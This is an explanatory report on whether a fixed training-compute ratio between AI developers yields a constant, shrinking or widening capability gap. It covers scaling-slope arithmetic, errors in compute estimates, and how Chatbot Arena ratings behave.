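# Training compute ratios and measured capability gaps between AI models

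## The question, its terms and the three possible answers

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers with more compute generally train more capable models, and some have many times as much as others. Researchers disagree about what happens to the capability gap between two developers when both increase their compute by the same factor. If one developer always trains with ten times the compute of the other, its lead in capability might stay the same, grow, or gradually disappear.

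People arguing about export controls often assume one of these answers. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to limit Chinese developers' compute. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America roughly 11 times China's compute. It argues that a compute advantage compounds into better algorithms and a durable lead, possibly of 12 to 24 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects America to keep about five times China's compute through 2027, but its scenario puts China only three to six months behind. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that for some capabilities such controls only delay a rival, which eventually catches up.

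### Compute, pretraining and reinforcement learning

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) counts every operation over the whole training process. When developers do not publish the figure, outsiders estimate it from the chips used and the training time, or from the size of the model and its training data. *Estimation*, the methods page for the research group Epoch AI's database of models, allows a factor of three in either direction for even its most confident entries.

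Researchers plot training compute on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance. The step from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP is as long as the step from 10^25 to 10^26, although the second adds ten times as many operations. They do this partly for convenience, since the compute of the largest training runs has grown by many orders of magnitude. The better reason is that capability seems to follow the logarithm. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale and found that estimated capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. On such a line, the capability gap between two models depends on the ratio of their compute rather than the difference in operations.

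Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, treats this stage as the main source of the intelligence that other methods then harness. The usual measure of pretraining is pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting held-out text, where lower is better. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it.

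Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through long chains of thought before they answer. The first were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024. Epoch AI observes that developers introduced heavier reinforcement learning, reasoning text and more compute when answering within the same few months, around when capabilities began to improve faster. Two models with equal training compute can therefore score quite differently if only one is a reasoning model.

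Most of the evidence on capability gaps comes from three yardsticks:

- On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, and the votes yield an Arena rating on a scale like the Elo scale of chess.
- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale that Epoch AI fits to models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.
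- The time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR measures, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time.

### Slope and offset

Suppose that in every generation, developer A trains its model with a constant r times the compute of developer B's model. A generation is a cohort of models that developers release in the same period or train with the same recipe, meaning the same algorithms and data. The question is how A's score minus B's changes from one generation to the next.

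The ratio r compares two models, and the ratio between two countries can be very different. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts American compute at 9 to 12 times China's, but many companies share each country's chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China pools most of its compute in one project with 10% of the world total, while the leading American project has 15–20%. A national ratio of 5 then becomes a ratio of between 1.5 and 2 for the two leading projects, which partly explains why the group forecasts such a short lag.

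The equation that Ho and colleagues use to relate capability to compute gives the question a precise form. With logarithms to base 10 and C for training compute, it reads:

score = k · log10(C) + b

Here k is the slope, the number of points a model gains from a tenfold increase in compute with the recipe held fixed. The offset, b, is the part of the score that compute does not explain. Subtracting B's score from A's leaves the difference between two logarithms, which is the logarithm of the ratio:

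gap = k · log10(r) + (offset of A − offset of B)

The gap does not depend on the absolute amount of compute. With equal offsets and a slope of 10 points, a twofold compute ratio gives a gap of about 3 points, a fivefold ratio 7, a tenfold ratio 10 and a hundredfold ratio 20.

The derivation assumes that A and B share a slope. If they do not, one can still write the identity with a single k, but the offsets must account for the difference in slope, so they will move further apart as both sides scale up, even if neither side changes its recipe.

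A line fitted through all known models overstates the effect of compute on capability, because algorithms improved over the same years. Ho and colleagues avoid this by fitting the line within families of models that share a recipe. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with four models each. For each tenfold increase in compute, capability rises by about 0.41 units in LLaMA, 0.46 in LLaMA 2 and 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1, on a scale where the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The newest family has the flattest slope, which might point to a shrinking gap, but twelve models are limited evidence. Ho and colleagues are also suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure, which they keep because they have no strong reason to exclude it.

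The offset covers everything else, including algorithms, data quality, post-training (work done on a model after pretraining) and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can raise B's score without adding A's earlier effort to B's compute figure, and Anthropic names it as one reason Chinese developers have stayed close. If a compute figure leaves out the reinforcement learning stage, the offset also includes whatever that stage adds to the score.

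Offsets rise over time with algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a fall of about sixfold a year, though their estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold. The speed of this progress does not affect the gap if both sides share in it, because equal rises in the two offsets cancel.

One of the main disputes is whether both sides share in algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Project argues that a large algorithmic difference between America and China is hard to sustain because secrets leak through published papers, poached researchers and the models themselves. Anthropic argues that discovering better algorithms depends on compute, since a developer with more of it can run more experiments. If so, r affects the offsets, and a fixed compute ratio could produce a growing difference between them.

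### The three patterns

With r fixed, the gap can change between generations only if the slope or the difference in offsets changes. It stays constant if both are stable or if their changes happen to cancel exactly. The table gives a toy example with invented numbers, using r = 10 so that log10(r) = 1.

| Pattern | Slope in generations 1, 2, 3 | Offset of A minus offset of B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
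| Constant | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Shrinking | 10, 8.5, 7 | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 8.5, 7 |
| Widening | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 2, 4 | 10, 12, 14 |

The gap would also fall to 7 points if the slope stayed at 10 and B's offset moved 3 points ahead of A's, perhaps through distillation. Someone who sees only the two scores and the compute ratio cannot tell whether extra compute now raises scores less for everyone, or still raises them as much as before and B has made up ground by other means.

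A widening gap can also come from a rising slope. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of an algorithm that has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25. If that multiplier grows evenly on a logarithmic scale, the slope rises by about 11%. A tenfold compute ratio that used to produce a 10-point gap would then produce a gap of about 11 points, even if both developers use the new algorithm.

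The pattern also depends on the units of the score. Suppose A's time horizon is two hours and B's is one, and a generation later they are twenty hours and ten. The difference has grown from one hour to ten, but A's horizon is still twice B's, so the gap on a logarithmic scale is unchanged. With percentage scores, a constant gap in capability can shrink. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of capability, which flattens out near 100%. If A stays one unit ahead of B on the underlying scale (with the benchmark's steepness set to 1), their scores might be 73% and 50% on a hard test but 98% and 95% on an easy one. Fogelson and colleagues make the general point that scores with a ceiling eventually converge, while closely related scores without one can show a lasting gap. They conclude that an analyst has to decide which units reflect what matters in practice before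 interpreting a trend.

The compute ratio in their set-up grows, so their results do not carry over directly to the fixed ratio used here. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), on which they build, compares a leader whose compute grows 3.6-fold a year through rising investment with a developer on a constant budget of $1,000. The difference in loss between them first rises and then declines, even though the compute ratio, r, keeps growing. On a scale that is linear in the logarithm of compute, the gap between the same two developers would widen because r is growing.

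### Points, months and compute multiples

People describe a lead in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse. A gap in points is the difference between two scores at one date. A lag is the number of months the weaker side needs to match a score the stronger side has already reached. A compute multiple is the factor by which the weaker side would have to increase its compute to match that score.

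With a fixed recipe, B must multiply its training compute by 10^(gap/slope) to match A's current model. In the third generation of the toy example, this multiple is still 10 in the shrinking case, where the gap is 7 points and the slope is 7. In the widening case it has risen to about 25, because A's 4-point advantage in offset is worth a factor of about 2.5, which multiplies its tenfold advantage in raw compute. Researchers often express this through effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for how efficiently a developer uses it.

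The multiple for an *old* score shrinks quickly, and much of the confusion arises here. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same improvements let every developer, including the leader, get more from a given budget. The cost of reaching last year's capability can therefore fall without the gap narrowing.

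Estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and gives its own estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025, which includes post-training. Suppose B starts with a tenth of A's compute and never adds to it. At a threefold fall per year, B matches A's original score after about 25 months. At Ho and colleagues' sixfold it takes about 15 months, at 16-fold about 10, and at 60-fold just under 7. In each case, the gap in points between A and B is unchanged at the end of that time, provided that A also holds its compute fixed and benefits equally from the new algorithms, and that the slope does not change.

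Converting a gap in ECI points into months requires a rate of progress, and that rate has changed. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An 8-point gap is about seven months at the faster rate and sixteen at the slower one. These conversions are rough: Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by 8 points on average and by four months, less than the seven that the faster rate implies. The best score rises in jumps, and it may have risen faster in 2026 than its longer-run average.

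The same arithmetic applies to a steady lag. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A seven-month lag equals a gap of about 3.5 points if progress is 6 points a year, and about 8 points if it is 14 points a year. If progress sped up from the first pace to the second while the lag stayed at seven months, the gap in points would more than double.

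## How training compute is estimated, and what its errors do to a comparison

A compute ratio is only as accurate as the two compute figures used to calculate it, and the developers of many leading models do not publish theirs. The largest public collection of such figures is Epoch AI's database, which held more than 3,700 models in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. When a paper reports a model's training compute, Epoch AI uses that number. Otherwise, it estimates the compute by counting operations or, if it can't do that, from the hardware used.

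### Counting operations and timing chips

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token that passes through the model costs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. That gives a simple formula:

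training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the model goes through the same text several times, every pass counts.

The original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most language models still follow, is a convenient example because its developers published the details of its training. It has 213 million parameters. About 62 million of them are in tables that convert words into numbers, and looking up a table takes no arithmetic, so the estimate counts only the other 151 million or so. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 151 million × 7.5 billion, or 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI also counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18. Including the tables by mistake would give 9.6 × 10^18, nearly 40% more than Epoch AI's count.

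Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula should include only the active parameters. If a model uses an eighth of its parameters per token, using the total would overstate its compute eightfold.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the training time, the chip's peak speed and utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Large training runs typically reach 30–50%. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. OpenAI did not say which number format it used, so Epoch AI assumed 16 bits, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion operations a second. This gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.35 × 10^22 at 50%. The assumed number format can matter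 more than utilisation. For a medical model called MedBERT, Epoch AI estimates that the unreported format could change the result by a factor of four.

When both methods fail, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves of score against compute for models with known compute, then reads off the compute that would explain an unknown model's scores. This may be a sensible way to fill a gap in a database, but using the estimate to study how scores depend on compute is circular, because the method places the new model close to the old curve. A fit that includes many such entries would tend to find the same slope in every generation, even if the true slope had changed. Epoch AI labels these entries and warns users to exclude them from such analyses.

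### How uncertain the figures are

Epoch AI gives each entry one of three grades, defined as 90% confidence intervals. A "Confident" figure should be right within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31. An entry still counts as "Confident" if only its utilisation is guessed. "Speculative" estimates depend almost entirely on plausible ranges for values nobody has reported. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of its hardware and training time. In other cases, according to Epoch AI's *AI models*, a developer has said only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points.

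These ranges apply to single models, and a ratio combines the errors of two. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the ratio between two "Confident" models is accurate to within a factor of about 5, so an apparent tenfold advantage could be anything from twofold to almost fiftyfold. Between two "Likely" models the factor is about 26, so an apparent tenfold advantage is compatible with no advantage. The ratio is more accurate when the two errors have a common cause. For example, if an analyst assumes 40% utilisation for both models and both developers reached only 30%, the mistake cancels out of the ratio.

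Some models have had no compute estimate. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a blog post that compared METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's compute figures, found no estimates for OpenAI's o1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, or Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet. These were among the most important closed models of their time, and most were early reasoning models. One commenter on the post had o3 guess the "effective training compute" of OpenAI's models, but conceded that this did not really make sense.

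### What a single figure leaves out

Even an accurate total would mix operations that do very different things. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind's policy team, says that Epoch AI adds up pretraining and post-training compute without weighting them and leaves out supporting work such as generating training data. (Epoch AI's methods page says that fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column, so readers may want to check what a given entry includes.) These choices mattered little when pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, but they matter a good deal now because of reinforcement learning.

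DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, is one of the clearest cases of a large capability gain from little extra training compute. It scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. That stage used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, which raised the total by only 0.08 orders of magnitude, so the model moves almost straight up a chart with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Epoch AI believes the same happened between GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and o1 scored 77%, probably with less than 10% extra training compute. This example is weaker because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also uses more compute on each answer.

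If developer A adopts such training a generation before developer B, the capability gap between them grows sharply while the compute ratio barely changes. The gap shrinks again when B adopts it too.

Reinforcement learning also makes the hardware method less accurate. The model spends much of this stage generating text, and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. A commenter on *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* estimated a utilisation of about 12% for a hypothetical model with 250 billion active parameters, compared with the 40% usually assumed for pretraining. If half of a model's chip time went on reinforcement learning at that rate, assuming 40% throughout would overstate the total operations by about half. The error would grow as developers moved more chip time to reinforcement learning, so it would affect the newest models most.

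The compute figure for a distilled "student" model normally covers only its own training. It omits the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model and to run it to produce the material that the student imitates. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, to help train the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models. If B's models are distilled and A's are not, the compute ratio between them looks larger than it would if B's total included the compute spent on its teacher models.

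Synthetic data raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. GPT-4o wrote much of the training text for Microsoft's phi-4, and generating it took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. Developers also use models to filter data, build reinforcement learning environments, and grade the answers given in them. Standard totals leave out most of this compute. An omission of 25% is small next to a factor-of-3 error in the total, but the compute used to train a teacher model could easily exceed the student's entire total.

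A model's score depends partly on the compute it uses to answer, which is not part of its training compute. Tools also affect the score. For example, o3 does better on some tests with tools than without, for the same training compute. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that if a model's score is still rising with extra computation when an evaluation stops, the reported result is only a lower bound. A tight limit on computation may therefore lower the score of a model that uses long reasoning well more than that of an older model that doesn't, making the gap between them look smaller than it is.

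### Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates against a leading developer's own statements. A partial check came on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. They also said that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the figure includes post-training, citing a clarification that McCandlish posted on social media.

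机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), in Chinese, gives the fullest account of the reasoning. Kaplan holds that algorithms have improved so fast that total training compute now tracks capability less well than pretraining loss does. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These views are compatible because experiments need a great deal of compute that isn't counted in a finished model's total. Two developers could train equally large models even if one had several times as much compute for experiments. The disclosure also supports Anthropic's existing argument, made since June 2026, for lowering the legal compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. Laws in California and New York use 10^26.

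Anthropic gave no totals for individual models. "Most" counts releases, so a small model counts as much as a flagship, and the statement could be true even if the largest models used much more than 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, a commentator who estimates the size of frontier models, thinks they did. In a reply to backslashN, he guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He puts Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, below that level.

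Nesov's revision of his own estimate shows how such a figure can go wrong. He had guessed that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. He now thinks 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each may be closer, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP under the standard formula. The total falls by a factor of about four, although the parameter count falls by less than a third and the tokens per parameter by half, because the parameter count enters the formula twice, once directly and once through the number of tokens. Nesov's evidence for the size of the model is indirect too. He looks for a size consistent with Anthropic's profit margins on running the model, and the answer depends on how efficiently he assumes the chips run.

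He had also assumed that Anthropic trained in an 8-bit number format and now leans towards 16-bit. Chips usually perform about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit, and Epoch AI counts each operation equally in either format. Two developers with identical chips and training times could therefore appear to differ twofold in compute because they chose different formats.

Nesov also suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI continue pretraining a model after its first release, so that several versions share one base. If so, a higher version number need not mean more compute, and he thinks Opus 5.0 may have used less than Opus 4.8. He also considers it possible that Opus 4.8 owes part of its ability to distillation from the larger Mythos 5, in which case its own compute total would leave out some of the compute behind that ability. Nesov presents these as guesses. But if public figures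 for Anthropic's models were often several times too high, as both the disclosure and his revision suggest, ratios based on them were too high by the same factor.

### What the errors do to a fitted slope

An analyst can estimate how much a tenfold increase in compute raises scores by plotting many models' scores against the logarithm of their estimated compute and fitting a straight line. Errors in the scores scatter the points up and down, which makes the slope less certain but does not bias it. Errors in the compute estimates scatter the points sideways and make the line too flat.

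The models that appear to have the most compute will include a disproportionate number whose compute the analyst has overestimated. Those models score lower than a model that really had that much compute, and pull down the right-hand end of the line. At the other end, models with underestimated compute score better than expected and pull it up. Statisticians call this regression dilution. If the errors are unrelated to the true compute and to anything else that affects the score, then in a large sample

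fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the models' true log compute and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose the models have a spread (a standard deviation) of one order of magnitude, and the errors a spread of half an order. V is then 1 and E is 0.25, so the analyst recovers 1/1.25 of the true slope and understates it by 20%. If the models' own spread is also only half an order of magnitude, V and E are equal and the analyst understates the slope by half.

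The table applies the same formula to Epoch AI's grades. For each grade, it assumes that errors follow a bell curve with the stated 90% interval and that every model in the sample has that grade.

| Grade | 90% interval | Spread of the error, in orders of magnitude | Share of true slope recovered if models' spread is 1 | Share recovered if models' spread is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 0.29 | 92% | 75% |
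| Likely | factor of 10 | 0.61 | 73% | 40% |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | 0.91 | 55% | 23% |

The last column is probably more relevant for leading models. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release, which leaves out most of the compute range. A commenter on *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* attributed the post's loose fit partly to its concentration on frontier models, and expected a much tighter fit with models of all sizes.

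Suppose that the true slope is 10 points in every generation, and that developers gradually stop publishing details. The fitted slope is about 9.2 in an early generation with "Confident" figures and a wide range of compute across models, but about 4 in a later one with "Likely" figures and a narrow range. The analyst would conclude that the capability gap produced by a tenfold compute advantage had shrunk by more than half, when it had not changed. Even with the models' spread in compute held at one order of magnitude, going from exact figures to "Likely" ones would lower the fitted slope from 10 to 7.3, a decline that would be a substantial finding if it were real.

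Overestimating the compute of only the newest models flattens the line further. Suppose three successive models use 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and score 0, 10 and 20 points, so the true slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. If the analyst overestimates the newest model's compute fourfold, the fitted slope drops to about 7.6. When the analyst fits each generation separately, overestimating every model in a generation by the same factor shifts the line to the right without changing its slope, but overestimating only the leader's compute lowers the slope. If a leader has ten times its rival's compute and a 10-point advantage, a fourfold overestimate would make it appear to have forty times the compute, and the slope between the two would come out at 6.2.

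Some errors steepen the fitted line instead of flattening it. This happens if totals omit a growing amount of supporting compute at the leading developers, because the newest and largest models then have more compute than their figures show. Regression dilution also depends on how the estimates were made. An analyst with no information about a particular model may assign it the typical compute of its generation. These estimates vary less than the true values, and if they are right on average for the models that receive them, they make the slope uncertain but do not flatten it. Real databases probably contain both this kind of error and the kind that flattens the slope. An analyst who knew the size of the errors could divide the fitted slope by the share in the table, but Epoch AI's grades are judgements, and a "Likely" grade sometimes reflects doubts about a model's parameter count or dataset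 rather than its compute.

Using only models with published compute is safer. Epoch AI lists Llama 3 among the models with known training compute, so poor compute data is unlikely to explain the flat slope that Ho and colleagues found in the LLaMA 3.1 family. But such a sample omits many of the models that people most want to compare. MIRI's study of algorithmic progress excluded proprietary models without good compute estimates, and a reply in the discussion beneath it concedes that this is a weakness, which would usually make the estimated rate of progress too low.

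## Gaps in Chatbot Arena ratings

Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 and is the only one of the three measures based on human votes. A visitor sees answers from two models and can vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote.

### From votes to ratings

The site, now called Arena, turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. The method gives each chatbot one number for its strength and assumes that its chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their numbers. For two models with ratings R_A and R_B:

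P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The 400 is a convention borrowed from chess. It means that a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one.

| Rating gap | Odds | Stronger model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| 50 points | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 points | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 points | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 points | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Rating gaps are additive, so if model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A beats C 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly. Comparisons across generations rely on such chains because models released years apart rarely appear in the same matchup.

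LMSYS, the research group that launched the site, first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. Most chatbots stay the same once released, so LMSYS switched to weighting all votes equally and fitting all the ratings at once, as it explained in the post *Chatbot Arena*. The fitted ratings are those that make the recorded votes most probable, with a tie counting as half a win for each side.

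Only differences between ratings are meaningful, not ratios, so a rating of 1,500 does not mean a model is 50% better than one rated 1,000. Adding 100 points to every model leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so the votes cannot determine the absolute level, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) proves. The publisher of the ratings has to set that level by convention, for example by holding one model's rating constant.

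Ratings also change when the models stay the same, because a newcomer's battles provide information about its opponents and Arena refits the whole table as votes come in. The Chinese outlet IT之家 reported a rating of 1,496 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max in early August 2026, when the model had just entered. In late November the rating was 1,484, according to the outlet's weekly summary of the leaderboard, *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Some of the 12-point fall may be sampling noise.

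Such changes in ratings are hard to interpret. In 2023, for example, LMSYS found that the March version of GPT-4 rated 1,201 and the June version 1,152. Voters might have preferred the March version, but the gap could also have come from a change in voters or opponents, because the March version was no longer on the site when the June version arrived and had never been compared with the newer models. To find out, LMSYS put the March version back into battles, and its results held up over the first 1,000 new votes.

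If developer A's model beats developer B's 64% of the time in every generation, the rating gap stays at 100 points, however good both models become. Unlike a percentage score, the rating scale has no ceiling, though there may be a limit to the differences voters can notice.

### Ratings against training compute

Few researchers have published regressions of Arena ratings on training compute. The two most useful ones pool models from different generations, so they don't show whether the slope has changed.

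*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* matched Arena's models with Epoch AI's database and kept the 27 with "Confident" compute figures. It regressed their scores on the logarithm of training compute and found a coefficient of 0.0298 (standard error 0.0050). Compute explained 59% of the variation in scores (R²), compared with 50% for dataset size and 15% for parameter count, each in its own regression on a slightly different set of models. The scores come from the paper's own extension of Arena's method, which treats ties as a separate outcome, and they are not in Arena points, so the coefficient can't be read as the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in compute. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.04, so a comparison between two generations with 27 such models each would only just detect a halving of the slope. Real generations would usually have fewer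 models and a narrower range of compute, which would make the estimates less precise.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report a much tighter relationship in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They started from 38 models and found that frontier models' ratings rise almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R² of at least 0.91. Their compute figure covers only pretraining and is adjusted downwards for models trained on more data than was efficient, which developers do to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. They emphasise the quality of the fit and do not discuss the slope, which is needed to convert a compute ratio into a rating gap.

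The high R² comes partly from how the models were chosen. The analysis counts a model as "frontier" only if no model with less compute has a higher rating. Among the models that meet this condition, ratings must rise with compute, even if the two are unrelated across all models.

The paper also includes a backtest, in which six forecasting methods were fitted to earlier models and used to predict later frontier models' benchmark scores. Predicting Arena ratings from compute, and then benchmark scores from those ratings, gave the largest error, about 20 percentage points. Using release date instead of compute reduced the error to about 10 points. These errors are noisy because there are few frontier models, but a stable linear relationship between compute and ratings should have given more accurate predictions. One plausible reason it didn't is algorithmic progress, which release date partly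 captures.

For comparison, there is a theoretical figure for compute spent on answering rather than training. Suppose A makes ten independent attempts at a task, B makes one, and all eleven attempts come from the same distribution of quality. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so A beats B with odds of ten to one, which correspond to a gap of 400 points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this slope of 400 points per tenfold increase as its reference for how efficiently AI agents use extra compute. In this idealised case, a given compute ratio produces the same gap at every scale. That may not hold for training compute, and the slope there has to be estimated from data.

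### A test within one model family

A better test would hold the training recipe fixed, as Ho and colleagues did with benchmark scores. An analyst would fit the slope of Arena ratings against training compute for a family of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same data and post-training, then compare it with the slope for the developer's next family.

Meta's Llama models allow a rough comparison between two sizes. Arena rated the Llama 3 models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters at 1,206 and 1,152. Their Llama 3.1 successors, released in July 2024, scored 1,244 and 1,170. Meta trained all four on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the larger model in each pair used about 9 times as much training compute as the smaller one. The gap grew from 54 points for Llama 3 to 74 for Llama 3.1, or from about 57 to about 79 points per tenfold increase in compute.

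The gap grew by 20 points, but this is weak evidence of a widening gap. If each of the four ratings is uncertain by 5 points, about what Arena reports for leading models, the increase is uncertain by about 10 points. Two sizes are also too few to show whether the line is straight. Ho and colleagues found a flat slope for LLaMA 3.1 on benchmarks, which is evidence against widening, although they compared LLaMA 3.1 with families earlier than Llama 3.

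A serious version of this comparison would need at least four sizes per family, with published compute, and both families on the site at the same time. The same voters would compare large models with small ones within each family, on the same mix of prompts. With 1,000 votes between two models about 100 points apart, the estimated gap is uncertain by about 22 points. Measuring the difference between two such gaps to within 10 points takes about 10,000 votes for each pair. Popular models collect that many in total (one version of Claude Opus 4.6 had over 67,000 by August 2026), but their votes are spread over dozens of opponents.

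### How a rating gap can narrow on its own

Voters can only reward differences that their prompts bring out. In *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, LMArena (the site's name in 2025) classed about 37% of prompts as hard. Suppose model A beats model B 76% of the time on those prompts, a 200-point gap, and half the time on the rest. A's overall win rate is then just under 60%, a gap of only 68 points. If B's successor also matches A on half of the hard prompts, the overall gap falls to about 34 points, while the gap on the remaining hard prompts is still 200.

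Llama 3 shows the same pattern. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (LMSYS, 2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the original GPT-4 on English prompts overall but ranked much lower on hard ones. The 70-billion-parameter model also won a smaller share of its battles against top models as prompts got harder. *What's up with Llama 3?* (LMSYS, 2024) notes that this model's answers were friendlier and more conversational than its rivals', especially in the battles it won.

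On the leaderboard of late November 2026, ranks 7 to 10 are within 2 points of each other. The 29th model is only 45 points behind the first, so voters would prefer the first to the 29th about 56% of the time. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 has the same rating, 1,503, as Claude Opus 4.6, which is several releases older. Fable's rating is provisional because it had just entered, but voters could easily miss a large gain in ability in ordinary conversation.

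Ties shrink the gap further because each counts as half a win for both sides. If two models are 200 points apart on decisive votes, the fitted gap is about 154 points when 20% of all their votes are ties, and about 112 when 40% are. A vote of "both are bad" has the same effect. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026), which copied Arena's method for its own experiment, counts it as half a win for each model.

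Voters' standards rose as models improved, at least in Chatbot Arena's early years. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) finds that the average rating of the models in battle rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, while the share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6%. For a fixed pair of unchanged models, the share rose steadily. Higher standards may help voters keep telling strong models apart. But if the votes that pick a winner between two old models split in the same proportion as before, more "both are bad" votes would shrink the rating gap without any change in either model. In any case, a 100-point gap from 2023 and one from 2024 reflect different standards.

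### Style and length

Voters also like long, well-formatted answers. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. A weaker model can therefore close part of a rating gap by writing longer, better-formatted answers.

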